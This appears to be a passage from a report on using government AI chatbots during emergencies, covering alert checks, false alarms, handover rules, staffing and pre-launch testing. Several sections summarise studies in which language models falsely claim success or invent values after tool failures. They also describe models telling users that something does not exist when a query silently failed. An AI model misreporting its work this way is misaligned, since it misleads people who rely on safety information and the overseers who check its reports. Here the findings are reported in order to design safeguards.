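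The main comparison holds even if all six of those count as failures. At least 52 of the full system's 66 responses (79%) would still have engaged correctly with the alert, compared with 25% for the blind version. A gap that large is unlikely to come from one rater's judgement.

The exact percentages are much less certain. The 69 alert cases came from only 59 independent events. The computer recording the alerts was in sleep mode for 77% of the period, so short-lived warnings, such as those for tornadoes and flash floods, are the most likely to be missing. No alert was rated Extreme, and there were almost no tornado, hurricane, heat or fire-weather alerts in late October. The full system received only each alert's headline details, without the official instructions. Nobody scored the quality of the advice, so a response that named the flood could count as correct even if it advised driving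 through the water.

### Alarms on quiet days

The 32 US cases with no active alert show how often each version raised an alarm anyway.

| Version | Any severity above "none" | "Moderate" or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0% | 0% |
| Alerts only | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| Blind | 96.9% | 46.9% |
| Blind with disclosure | 100% | 46.9% |

With alerts and a neutral prompt, the model raised some alarm in 28 of the 32 quiet cases, but 27 of those alarms were "minor". Whether these count as false alarms is debatable, since a model that has to name a main concern will tend to find one. At the stricter threshold, this version did almost as well as the full system. The blind versions did badly at both thresholds.

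Quiet days greatly outnumber dangerous ones in most places, so even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a chatbot gets 1,000 questions about the weather, 50 of them from places with an active alert. If it raises some alarm in 87.5% of the other 950 cases, it will give about 831 false alarms. Even if it also catches all 50 real alerts, 94% of its alarms will be false. At a false alarm rate of 3.1%, it would give about 30 false alarms.

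The full system raised no false alarms in the test, but with only 32 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 11%, which would mean around 100 false alarms per 1,000 questions.

Part of the difference between the two prompts came from one sentence in Stormwise's own prompt, which tells the model to say plainly and briefly when there are no active alerts and not to invent urgency. Fadurudeen preregistered a prediction about this sentence. Adding it to the neutral prompt cut false alarms from 28 of 32 cases to 10, but removing it from the full prompt raised them only from zero to one.

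So the sentence helps a sparse prompt a great deal, but something else in the full prompt has much the same effect, and he did not identify it. Developers should tell the model what to do when there are no alerts, but they have to test the whole prompt to learn whether the instruction works.

### Test warnings and missing answers

All ten tsunami cases in an early version of the dataset were test messages, which the weather service periodically broadcasts nationwide and marks "Test" in the status field of the alert record. Fadurudeen noticed this only because the model correctly identified one as a test. He removed them from the study, but Stormwise did not check the status field either, so it could have presented a test tsunami warning to a user as real.

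Four of the study's 585 calls to the model failed, all of them in the full system. Three of the four involved active alerts in Phoenix and Los Angeles, so 3 of the 69 alert cases (4.3%) got no guidance. The system limited each response to 500 tokens (the word fragments that LLMs produce). When the researcher repeated the failed cases, the responses used between 439 and 488 tokens, so he infers that ordinary variation had pushed the original responses over the limit and cut off required parts.

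Complicated alerts need the longest answers, so a limit like this tends to fail in the worst conditions. Raising the limit takes a one-line change, which he had proposed for Stormwise but not yet made. A chatbot also needs a fixed message that links to official alerts and appears whenever the model returns nothing usable.

### Why the disclosure instruction did not help

In this study, telling a chatbot to admit that it can't see alerts did not reduce false reassurance. The rate was higher with the instruction, but chance could easily explain the difference, since 14 cases got false reassurance only with the instruction and 9 only without it. The model mostly did not follow the instruction, and only 12 of its 69 responses were counted as disclosing that it couldn't see alerts. Any response that both disclosed this and gave false reassurance was counted as a disclosure. If all 12 did both,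 the true rate of false reassurance with the instruction would be 62% instead of 44.9%.

In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) got a much better result from a similar instruction. They gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed, for example by timing out or returning old data, and collected 3,600 responses. Without special instructions, 22.8% of responses claimed a success that had not happened. An instruction to be open about the failure cut this to 9.3%, and a form with four required fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) cut it to 0.8%.

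Fadurudeen notes that the two settings differ but can't explain the contrast. One difference is that the models in the tool-failure tests had evidence that something had gone wrong, whereas the blind weather assistant never received an alert. Other work suggests that this matters a lot. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tools that never returned a usable value. None of the responses made up a value or a false excuse when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% did when the tool reported success with the value blanked out.

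In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found the same pattern in six models working through longer tasks. The models treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a plausible wrong value. Asking two of the models to check every result made no difference.

But visibility can't be the whole explanation, because the disclosure instruction stated that the weather assistant could not see alerts. The required answer format may matter more. The assistant had to choose one of five severities, and none of them was "unknown". Zhu and colleagues found that false claims were concentrated in tasks that pressed for an answer. In the first three models they tested, the rate of false claims was 85% when the user demanded a choice between given options, but near zero for neutral requests. A compulsory severity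 field may have a similar effect.

The results from Sethi and colleagues also suggest that the format of the answer matters. Asking the model to verify the tool's output reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 6.5%, and requiring it to write "OK" or "FAILED" on a separate line before answering reduced them to 0.9%. The weather assistant might likewise have disclosed its blind spot more often if its answer format had included a field for whether anyone had checked the alerts. Nobody has tested this, although a test would be cheap, since the main weather study cost $4.73 in model fees.

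The studies also measure different things. The response "conditions look calm" doesn't include a claim that anybody checked for alerts, so it might not count as a false claim of success. Models vary in how they respond to instructions, and the weather study used only one model. The instruction about openness cut false claims from 34% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3.

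Neither of the studies with encouraging results included tools that worked, so they can't show how often the extra fields would make a chatbot report a failure that hadn't happened. Such false alarms would be a serious fault if they occurred on every quiet day.

### "None found" and "not checked"

An empty list of alerts can mean that the weather service has issued none for the user's area. It can also mean that the request failed, used the wrong location or never ran. Fadurudeen concludes that an assistant should treat "no alert found" and "alerts not checked" as different states and tell the user which one applies.

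LLMs are bad at telling, on their own, whether an empty result means that nothing exists or that the query failed. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial data services from 27 vendors. In one people-search service, a request for staff with the seniority "vp" returned 28,417 results, while "vice_president" returned none, with no error message. Twelve models given silent failures like this detected them in 12% of cases, and in 41% they told the user that the thing they had asked about did not exist. An alert service could fail in the same way if it accepts a county code in the wrong format and returns an empty list.

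Services can prevent silent failures by publishing their permitted values in a form that software can check. Services that did this returned an error for all 111 malformed requests that the researchers sent. When services gave the permitted values only in a written description, 44 of 61 malformed requests failed silently.

The remedy from the fabrication study needs a change before it can work for alerts. Its instruction tells the model to write "FAILED" whenever a tool returns an empty result, but an empty result is the normal, correct one on a day without alerts. Ordinary software can tell the difference better than the LLM can. It can confirm that the service recognised the location, that the request succeeded and that the data is recent, and only then record that someone has checked. The chatbot can then choose its wording from that record:

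| State | What the chatbot can tell the user |
|---|---|
| Checked, alert active | The alert, its area, when it expires and the official instructions |
| Checked, none found | Which service had no active alerts, for which place and at what time |
| Check failed or never ran | That it doesn't know whether an alert is active, and where to look |
| Place outside coverage | That it has no alert information for that place, and where to look |
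| Location unclear | Nothing about alerts until the user has given a location |

When a location is outside its coverage, Stormwise already reports it to the model as unsupported instead of passing an empty list.

Developers often write code that returns an empty list when a request fails, so that the program doesn't crash. The LLM then receives the same result whether the request failed or found nothing, and no prompt can restore the missing information.

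A chatbot should also track the status of each source separately, because it may reach the weather service but not the county's evacuation orders. It should then answer with something like "The National Weather Service has no active alerts for your area, but I can't see evacuation orders. Your county sheriff has those."

A search through web pages can't establish that there is no alert. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search tool, unlike a data service, can't detect when it has failed. If a RAG system finds no page about an evacuation, the search may have missed a page that exists.

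A chatbot that successfully checks for alerts and finds none can say "No active alerts as of 3:10 p.m." It doesn't have the evidence to say "You're safe," because a creek can rise before anyone has issued a warning.

### What other disaster tests measure

Most tests of LLMs on disasters measure knowledge and reading rather than awareness of live alerts. An older study, *AI-assisted Protective Action*, asked emergency managers to rate ChatGPT's advice on hazards such as floods and hurricanes. The managers found the advice accurate but incomplete, and rated its evacuation information lowest.

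The largest recent test is by Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DisastQA*. It has 2,000 multiple-choice questions and 1,000 open ones, covering eight kinds of disaster. Twenty models answered with no source text, with the right passage mixed among four misleading ones, and with the right passage alone. For 200 of the open questions, people also checked what share of the essential facts each answer contained. Four of the models show the range:

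| Model | Multiple choice: no text / mixed / ideal | Essential facts covered: no text / mixed / ideal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.1% / 96.7% / 99.7% | 87.1% / 93.5% / 94.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.2% / 95.4% / 96.7% | 84.7% / 91.5% / 96.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 88.7% / 96.3% / 99.7% | 79.1% / 87.1% / 94.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 80.3% / 89.8% / 98.1% | 72.9% / 69.7% / 89.7% |

Source text helped every model on the multiple-choice questions. With the ideal passage, the small Qwen model matched GPT-5.2, so a city that runs a cheaper model can make up for much of the model's weakness with a better search. The open questions were harder, and Gemma-7B covered fewer of the essential facts with the mixed passages than with no text.

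The researchers' claim that performance "degrades sharply" when the text includes misleading passages is true of some small models, but GPT-5.2 lost only three points on multiple choice and about one on essential facts. Stronger models have come out since.

These scores can't show how a chatbot would behave during a live warning. The mixed text always included the right passage, so no question tested what a model does when the crucial alert is missing. The score for essential facts also penalizes omissions but not errors, so an answer could include every required fact, wrongly add that the danger had passed, and still get a perfect score.

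### When a place name suggests a disaster

People have to tell a chatbot where they are to get local information, and the place name can itself distort the answer. *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) showed this by asking 27 models whether buildings in satellite images had disaster damage, changing only a short sentence that named a place. In one example, a model correctly reported no damage in an image of the port of Beirut taken before the 2020 explosion, but reported damage in the same image when the request named the port.

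| Place named in the request | Damage reported in images of intact buildings | Damage reported in images of damaged buildings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The place shown, site of a known disaster | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A place with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |

A false alarm here means damage reported in a picture of intact buildings, whether or not there was an official alert. Naming a disaster site in the request made the models report more damage in pictures of both damaged and intact buildings, but did not make them better at telling the two apart. When the request also gave the date of the disaster, false alarms rose to 21.6%. Naming a place with no famous disaster made the models miss more real damage.

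The models seem to have been drawing on memorised training data. The effect was larger for disasters they had more information about. In open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, it disappeared for recent disasters that they could not identify.

Telling the models to rely only on what the image showed, a common precaution, cut the increase in false alarms from 14.5 percentage points to 3.3, but it also lowered the share of real damage they detected by 21.3 points. Even when the request stated the true share of damaged buildings, including the place and date still raised false alarms by 6.6 points. An instruction to be cautious can make a model report less damage overall, but it doesn't help the model identify which buildings are damaged.

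The experiment used satellite images and simulated decisions, with no human analyst to catch mistakes. Most government chatbots answer from text, and nobody has shown that naming a town affects them the same way. But the risk is plausible for a chatbot that has no alert data and has to guess. It might give an alarming answer on a quiet day to someone in a town famous for a past wildfire, or a calm answer as a fire approaches a town with no such history. A chatbot that reads the alert record for an address has much less need to guess, though the LLM can still add information from its training data when it writes the answer.

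### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

Two studies of tornado warnings, both summarised by Fadurudeen, give mixed support to the idea that false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, known as the "cry wolf" effect. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele, Philips and Scott, 2015) found that people differ widely in what they call a false alarm. A county's actual share of false alarms predicted how residents responded to warnings, but not how many false alarms they thought they had experienced. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and concluded that fears of the effect may be exaggerated.

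These findings may not carry over to chatbots. The false alarms in the tornado studies are official warnings of tornadoes that didn't occur, whereas a chatbot's false alarm is a warning that no authority has issued. Users can often discover this by checking the weather service's website. They might then lose trust in only the chatbot, or in the weather service too, because the chatbot carries a government's name. Nobody seems to have measured which is more likely.

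The harm from false reassurance is easier to predict than the harm from false alarms. People who receive a warning usually look for confirmation before they act, by watching what their neighbours do, turning on the television or searching online, which can delay them by minutes or hours. Many people who ask a chatbot about a warning will therefore be deciding whether to believe one they have just received, and a reassuring answer could persuade them to stay.

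## Declining to answer and handing over to people

A chatbot that can't tell whether a warning is still in force has four options: answer anyway, ask for a missing detail, point to an official page, or hand over. A handover passes the person to a human or an emergency number.

When a resident asks "do I have to leave?", a chatbot can answer, ask for their address, link to a web page or hand them over to a person. The answer may be false. Asking for the address takes time, which is wasted if the chatbot has no data for that address. A link leaves a frightened person to work through a page alone, and a handover may lead to a call that nobody answers. The best choice depends on how likely the chatbot's answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do.

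### The rule for answering

Let *p* be the probability that the chatbot's answer is right, *W* the cost of a wrong answer and *H* the cost of a handover. Assume for now that a right answer costs nothing and that the person who takes over always gets it right. Answering then costs (1 − *p*)*W* on average, and handing over costs *H*. The chatbot should answer only if

(1 − *p*)*W* < *H*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *H*/*W*

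If a wrong answer about evacuation does 200 times as much harm as handing the question to a person, the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 99.5% likely to be right. If long queues make a handover four times as harmful, the threshold falls to 98%. For a question about trash collection, a wrong answer might do only four times as much harm as a handover, so the threshold would be 75%.

Nobody has measured the ratio of 200, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. A ratio of 100 gives a threshold of 99%, and a ratio of 1,000 gives 99.9%. Both thresholds are far above the 90% accuracy that GOV.UK Chat reaches on everyday questions.

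The harm from a wrong answer also depends on whether it tells someone to stay or to leave. If wrongly telling someone to stay does as much harm as 200 handovers, and wrongly telling someone to leave does as much as 20, the thresholds are 99.5% for "you can stay" and 95% for "leave". A chatbot can therefore pass on an evacuation order on somewhat weaker evidence than it needs to tell someone they can stay at home.

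Call-takers can also be wrong. If this happens with probability *q*, the expected loss from a handover is *H* + *qW*, and the threshold becomes 1 − *q* − *H*/*W*. With *q* at 1% and *W*/*H* still at 200, the threshold is 98.5%. A call-taker who reads from the same outdated page as the chatbot may be wrong just as often, and then the handover only adds delay.

### Asking for a detail or giving a link

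A clarifying question is worthwhile when the missing detail could change the answer. Suppose the chatbot is 90% likely to be right about an evacuation without the person's address and 99.8% likely with it, and a wrong answer is 200 times as bad as a handover. Answering at once is then as bad, on average, as 20 handovers. If the extra exchange is a tenth as bad as a handover, asking and then answering is on average about half as bad as handing over, so the chatbot should ask. But if it has no evacuation data, the address can't improve its answer, and it should hand over without asking.

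The wording of the question also matters. Atlanta's 311 chatbot asks users "In which city?", which confused all 16 people whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed. They all typed "Atlanta", meaning the metropolitan area, which has 140 municipalities, but the chatbot required the name of one municipality. Trouble entering a location stopped people from filing a report in 10 of the interviews and 8 of the survey comments. In a flood, a chatbot should ask for a street address or let people share their phone's location, then work out which authority is responsible.

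Linking to a page uses no staff time, but it only helps if the page has the answer and the user can find it there. One of the people in Atlanta wanted to know how to get a business licence under rules that had recently changed. The chatbot linked to general information about licences, and the person phoned 311 instead. In an evacuation, the best reply can be a link to the county's live map, but sending people to the county's home page is little better than refusing to answer.

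### Why a model's confidence is a weak estimate of *p*

The rule needs a value for *p*, and the obvious source is the LLM itself, which could decline questions it can't answer correctly. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests how reliably models do this, using factual questions in fields such as health and law and penalising wrong answers but not refusals. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were wrong, partial or declined. A model with a rate of 50% gives a wrong answer to half of the questions it fails to get right.

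In late October 2026, the rates for leading models were 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

These percentages are not overall error rates, because they leave out every question that the model got right. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and the figures together show roughly how each model's responses divide:

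| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |

Claude Opus 5.5 knew the most, but its definite answers were less reliable than Gemini 4 Argon's, and even those were far below 99.5% reliable. That standard would be unfair for a hard test of recall, and a government chatbot that reads official text should do much better. But the test shows that a model's willingness to answer is poor evidence that it knows the answer.

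An operator can also unintentionally change how often a chatbot guesses by switching models or settings. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's guessing rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort but 11% at high effort. The Government Digital Service sensibly built GOV.UK Chat so that it can switch to new models, but each switch could change how often the chatbot guesses.

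Developers can instead ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates this number as text, just as it generates its answers, and the number means little until someone has checked how many of the answers marked "99%" were right. This is hard to check for evacuations, because they are rare and each one is different.

An LLM's stated confidence also can't reflect facts the LLM never received. It may be right to be certain about what this morning's page says, even though the road has closed since. Under the simple model used earlier, in which a list of closed roads changes every three hours on average, a copy has at least a 99.5% chance of still being correct only if it is less than 54 seconds old. For 98%, it can be up to about three and a half minutes old.

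For current conditions, the software checks described earlier estimate *p* better than the LLM's tone does. They test whether a query succeeded and whether the record is recent and covers the user's address. The LLM can still misstate a record that passes these checks, so the software should insert the crucial sentence, such as the order itself, word for word.

### Triggers that bypass the model

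In some situations, the chatbot shouldn't estimate *p* at all. Fixed code should recognise them and choose the reply before the LLM writes anything.

| Trigger | How the software can recognise it | What the user should get |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to life | Phrases such as "trapped" or "water coming in", in every language the chatbot accepts, plus a classifier for other wordings | The emergency number, then one line of approved advice |
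| A personal instruction | A question about what this person should do, such as "must I leave?" | The official order for the address, copied exactly, or the authority that can give one |
| A location without coverage | An address outside the area of the alert or evacuation data | A statement that the chatbot has no data for that place, and who does |
| Missing or expired data | A failed query, or a record past its expiry time | What the chatbot doesn't know, and a live source or a person |
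| Repeated failure | Two refusals, two rewordings of one question, or a request for a human being | A person, who can see the conversation |

The trigger for detecting danger has to be broad, because people don't describe danger in predictable words. "The stairs are hot" may be the only sign that a house is on fire. A broad trigger will also catch harmless messages, but showing the emergency number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm. At 10,000 questions an hour, a trigger that wrongly fires on 2% of them shows the number to 200 people. If one in ten of them calls, the emergency line gets 20 needless calls an hour. Connecting them all automatically would make that 200, so the chatbot should display the number and let people decide whether to call.

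Counting refusals isn't enough to detect repeated failure. Zhou and colleagues found that Atlanta's chatbot often answered a related question instead of saying that it couldn't answer the one asked. One interviewee described its replies as "somewhat close, but still not the question that you need to have". A count of refusals would treat such replies as successes. Another resident wrote in a survey comment, "Why do I have to play 50 questions to get my garbage collected?" Repeated rewording is a better signal of failure, since people rarely ask the same thing three times after a useful answer.

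### What a good handover includes

When someone is in danger, the chatbot has to give the emergency number before any explanation, apology or request for details, because that person may read only one line. The software should take the number from a fixed list for the user's location (911 in the United States, 999 in Britain), not have an LLM write it, and should let the user call it with one tap. People who can't safely speak also need to know whether the local emergency call centre accepts texts.

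Most handovers are less urgent and go to an adviser or a local official. The adviser should receive the question, the address, the user's language and everything the chatbot has told the user. The last item is easy to overlook, but without it the adviser can't correct a wrong answer, such as "no evacuation order".

People in Atlanta had to start again by phone when the chatbot couldn't help. In one case it couldn't find a report from its case number, but a 311 representative found it and explained its status. Zhou and colleagues call this a "double step" and conclude that it makes people trust the chatbot less. One interviewee suggested bringing a live agent into the chat "when it starts going wonky". The 16 interviewees were unusually interested in civic life and too few to show how many residents want this, but their accounts make the inconvenience clear.

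Passing context to an adviser conflicts with protecting privacy. GOV.UK Chat filters out personal information, so it would have no address to pass on. A service could ask for the address again at handover, with the user's permission, and send it only to the adviser, not to the LLM.

Users who are handed over to a person must also get a reply. A city official told Zhou and colleagues that Atlanta's system automatically closes chatbot cases at a preset deadline, even if nobody has dealt with them. During a flood, such a rule could drop a family from the queue while they were still waiting. Only a person should be able to close a request, and users should see the expected wait, keep their place if the connection fails, and be able to choose a call back or a text message.

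A chatbot's message declining to answer needs careful wording, because anxious people can read a procedural message as a decision. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sent survivors letters asking for insurance documents. The letters began with "assistance not approved" in bold, followed by "not currently approved" and then "no decision". The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in April 2026 that some survivors took the letters for refusals. Similarly, if a chatbot without access to evacuation orders says "I can't find an evacuation order for your street", someone could read that as permission to stay.

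### How many people a handover needs

Suppose a chatbot gets 10,000 questions an hour during a storm and leaves 12% of them unanswered, the same share as GOV.UK Chat does on everyday topics. If all 1,200 of those users speak to someone for six minutes, they need 7,200 minutes of conversation every hour, which keeps 120 staff busy without a pause. In general:

staff talking at once = questions per hour × share handed over × minutes per call / 60

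A centre with exactly 120 staff would still build a queue, because calls arrive unevenly. A common rule of thumb is to add roughly the square root of the load, which here means 11 more people. With 131 staff, standard queueing formulas put the average wait at well under a minute. With only 60, the centre can take 600 calls an hour while 1,200 arrive. If nobody hangs up, 600 people are waiting after the first hour, and the last of them will wait another hour.

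A cautious answering rule makes the queue longer. If a threshold of 99.5% led the chatbot to hand over 40% of questions, the centre would need 400 staff. Longer waits make each handover worse for the person asking, which lowers the appropriate threshold. An agency has to set the threshold and the staffing together, and keep trained staff for questions that only a person can settle. Many of the unanswered 12% could go to an official page instead.

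### When nobody picks up

Helplines staffed by people have failed badly in recent disasters. GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* analyses calls to FEMA's helpline, which survivors use to apply for aid and check their applications. Although the helpline does not handle rescues, its surges in calls are similar to those that staff would have to handle if a chatbot passed users on to them.

| Period | Calls unanswered | Average wait |
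|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles wildfires, 7 to 31 January 2025 | 1% | Minimal for most calls |
| The day before Hurricane Milton's landfall, October 2024 | 39% of more than 124,000 calls | Over 26 minutes |
| The two weeks after Milton | Up to 77% in a day | Peak of 2 hours 14 minutes |
| Texas floods, 6 to 10 July 2025 | Up to 84% | Peak of about an hour, over three days |

The averages cover only the calls FEMA answered, so they leave out callers who gave up. After Milton, the average wait didn't stay below ten minutes from one day to the next until 1 November, 23 days after landfall.

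The size of the disaster alone does not explain these failures. By the end of September 2025, FEMA had received about 275,000 applications for aid after the Los Angeles fires but fewer than 11,000 after the Texas floods. Yet it answered nearly everyone who called after the fires and left most callers unanswered at the worst point after the floods. Between the two disasters, it had cut its surge support by about half because call volumes were returning to normal. The helpline serves the whole country, so some of July's callers were probably asking about other disasters. FEMA officials also said that an automated phone system gives priority to people registering for the first time, so they were more likely to get through.

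The answering rule can take unanswered calls into account. Suppose a handover carries a penalty of 1 if someone picks up and 20 if nobody does, and a wrong answer carries a penalty of 200. If 1% of calls go unanswered, the average handover penalty is about 1.2, and the chatbot should answer only when it is at least 99.4% likely to be right. If 84% go unanswered, the average penalty is about 17 and the threshold falls to 91.5%. An answer that is 92% likely to be right is still just as dangerous, and the rule allows it in the second case only because most handover calls go unanswered.

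### The case for chatbots as relief

These waits are the strongest argument for using chatbots in emergencies, because callers who only want to know which documents to send delay those whose cases need judgement. *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, the British government's launch announcement for GOV.UK Chat, makes the same argument for ordinary times, saying the chatbot will free frontline staff for complex cases.

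FEMA is in the early stages of developing "intelligent virtual assistance" to help survivors apply without using the phone line. In September 2025 it was still working out how to buy the technology. About 70% of applicants already use its website. FEMA has also introduced a simpler tool, an online tracker that shows the status of an application and any missing documents. More than 239,000 survivors had used it by January 2026, about seven months after its launch. A database lookup like this can reduce calls to the helpline without an LLM.

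Whether a chatbot reduces calls depends on how many of its users would otherwise have phoned. In the example of 10,000 questions an hour, the chatbot sends 1,200 people to the phones. If fewer than 1,200 of its users would have called without it, it increases the load. If half would have called, it reduces the staff needed from 500 to 120, provided that people don't also call to check its answers. Trendall reports the British technology department's estimate that a chatbot could deal with up to half of the queries at some call centres, but this is a forecast, not a measured fall in calls.

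The people who gain most from a successful chatbot may be those who never use it. In June 2025 FEMA stopped sending teams door to door to register survivors. State officials told GAO that those visits had helped people who were older or disabled, lived in rural areas, or had no phone or internet access. If a chatbot takes routine questions from people with smartphones, an older caller with a landline has a better chance of getting through. Callers benefit only if the agency keeps its call-takers. Cutting them after a quiet season because the chatbot seems to be handling demand would repeat what happened before the Texas floods.

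### Overload and outages

A chatbot can also develop a queue when questions arrive faster than it can answer them. At GOV.UK Chat's average of 10.7 seconds per answer, a system receiving 10,000 questions an hour would have about 30 answers in progress at any moment. If the model's supplier allows only 20 at once, the system can answer about 6,700 questions an hour. After an hour, about 3,300 people would be waiting, and a new user would wait about half an hour. Many of them will submit their question again, which makes the queue longer.

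The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat "coped comfortably with demand" in its pilots. But the app pilot received 2,670 questions over four weeks, or about four an hour, so that result doesn't show how the chatbot would cope in a national emergency.

An overloaded service should cut back in a planned order. It can first stop generating answers to questions that can wait, such as those about passports and pet adoption, and keep its capacity for questions about the emergency. It can answer the most common emergency questions, such as where the shelters are, with approved replies that don't need an LLM. If no answer appears within a set time, perhaps 15 seconds, the user should automatically see a static page with the emergency number, the official alert page, the local authority's phone line and the time of the last update.

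That page should be small and mostly text, and it should run on servers that don't depend on the chatbot or its suppliers. An app can store a copy on the phone. The copy should contain only phone numbers and standing advice, because a stored list of open roads would soon be wrong. When mobile networks are congested, a text message may arrive when a web page won't load. Agencies can use texts to send alerts and to reply to a few fixed keywords, such as a postal code that returns the nearest shelter. They need to reach people with no signal or no power by radio, siren or door-to-door visits.

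A chatbot and its backup can also fail at the same time, as Malawi's chatbot and emergency call centre did during the pandemic. A chatbot and its phone line should therefore not share a building or network, or be set up so that one unpaid bill cuts off both.

A chatbot outage causes more trouble when more people use the chatbot. Atlanta's chatbot handled 1,069 cases a month in 2024, or 2.58% of the city's 311 requests, so the other channels could easily absorb them. But if a chatbot that takes 10,000 questions an hour goes down and 30% of its users phone instead, the call centre needs 300 staff to answer them. An agency has to plan for that call volume before it encourages people to rely on the chatbot.

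### What current services offer

GOV.UK Chat still does not appear to connect users to an adviser. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) proposed exploring a handover to departments' customer support. In March 2026 the team reported that some people in the pilots had wanted an adviser who could see their personal information, and that a handover within the chat was a longer-term aim. At the launch in May, Government Digital Service was still exploring how to help people who need to contact a department directly.

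Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app*, a page of the government's digital roadmap, lists improvements to the chatbot's answers but no plan to hand users over to a person. A more conversational version, with replies that start to appear in seconds, is planned for March 2027.

Comments about personal cases under the team's blog posts show the demand for a person to ask. One commenter couldn't link an electronic visa to an account, another had trouble proving their identity to the companies register, and a third wanted a promised discount on a council tax bill. None of these were emergencies, but they suggest that people who can't find someone to ask will post their questions wherever they can.

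Ask CAL FIRE couldn't transfer people to a representative at its launch either, and most of the COVID-19 chatbots that Lim and colleagues reviewed had no additional human support. An agency can fix part of this problem without hiring anyone. The GOV.UK app already asks for a postcode to link people to their local council's website. If the chatbot used the same lookup, it could give the household in Tewkesbury the council's flood page and phone number, with 999 listed above them.

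## Testing before crisis use

An agency can test before a flood whether its chatbot would give a household in Tewkesbury the right phone number. Ordinary accuracy tests aren't adequate for this, because they include few questions about danger and the situation doesn't change during the test. Testing for crisis use has to start before the agency chooses a vendor and continue for as long as the chatbot is open to the public.

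### Setting the pass marks

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who studies how governments use AI, told The Markup that an agency should decide how well a chatbot must perform before it selects a vendor. Ideally, an independent third party would write the benchmarks. Without benchmarks, an agency can easily end up accepting whatever the product does. Two years after New York launched its chatbot, officials and auditors were still disputing which questions to count in the accuracy figure and which time limit applied.

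The four types of emergency question need different pass marks. Agencies can set them using the rule for answering, which compares the harm of a wrong answer with the harm of a handover. The marks below are only illustrations, and each agency would have to choose its own.

| Question type | Share of given answers that must be right | Lowest acceptable answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standing preparedness advice | 95% | 95% |
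| Current conditions | 99.5% for "no alert" or "the road is open", 95% for a reported hazard | 80% |
| Personal instructions | 99.5% for "you can stay", 95% for "leave" | None, if everyone else reaches the right authority |
| Aid after a disaster | 90% | 90% |

The last column matters because a chatbot could meet any accuracy mark by refusing nearly every question.

Alaska's court system built a chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), to guide people through probate, the legal process of passing on a dead person's property. The court system's administrative director, Stacey Marz, said that "we need to be 100% accurate", according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026). That is a reasonable goal, but it can't serve as a pass mark because no test, however long, can show that a chatbot never makes a mistake.

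An independent body for this work may be emerging in the United States. In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that tests AI models on datasets their developers can't see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that outside experts can supply the data and NIST will run leading models on it. Emergency managers could contribute questions about floods and wildfires. The results would help an agency choose a model, but the agency would still have to test its complete chatbot, including its own pages, search and prompt. There is also no settled method to copy. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

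### Collecting the questions

Mila Gascó-Hernandez, who researches government chatbots at the University at Albany, advises agencies to identify the questions people are likely to ask and check that those questions represent the whole population they serve. She says members of the public should then try the chatbot before launch.

The best test questions are those people asked in earlier disasters, such as in helpline calls and searches on the agency's website. Testers should remove personal details but should not correct misspellings, add missing town names or split up double questions. Staff who make up their own questions tend to use the agency's vocabulary, which may be why Cal Fire's testers missed "go bag".

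Public trials also reveal problems that experts would not score as errors. Early versions of AVA offered condolences, but the people who tried it, some of them perhaps grieving, were tired of hearing them, so the team removed them. Someone fleeing a fire might feel the same about an opening sentence of sympathy, which also pushes the instruction further down the screen.

Alaska's team wrote 91 test questions, such as which form transfers the title of a dead relative's car, then recorded AVA's answers and judged their accuracy and clarity. Reviewing 91 answers by hand after each revision took too long, so the team cut the list to 16, keeping some questions that AVA had got wrong, some complicated ones and some basic ones that people would ask often. (The page for the *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader's Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026), which links to both lists, gives the number as 15.)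 A list this short is good for catching old errors that return, but much too short to establish an error rate.

Each test question needs a correct answer from the authority responsible for the subject, with a note of when that answer stops being true. The agency should withhold some of the questions from the vendor. Otherwise the vendor may tune the chatbot to the test questions, and the score will be a poor measure of its accuracy on new ones.

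### Rewording and repeating

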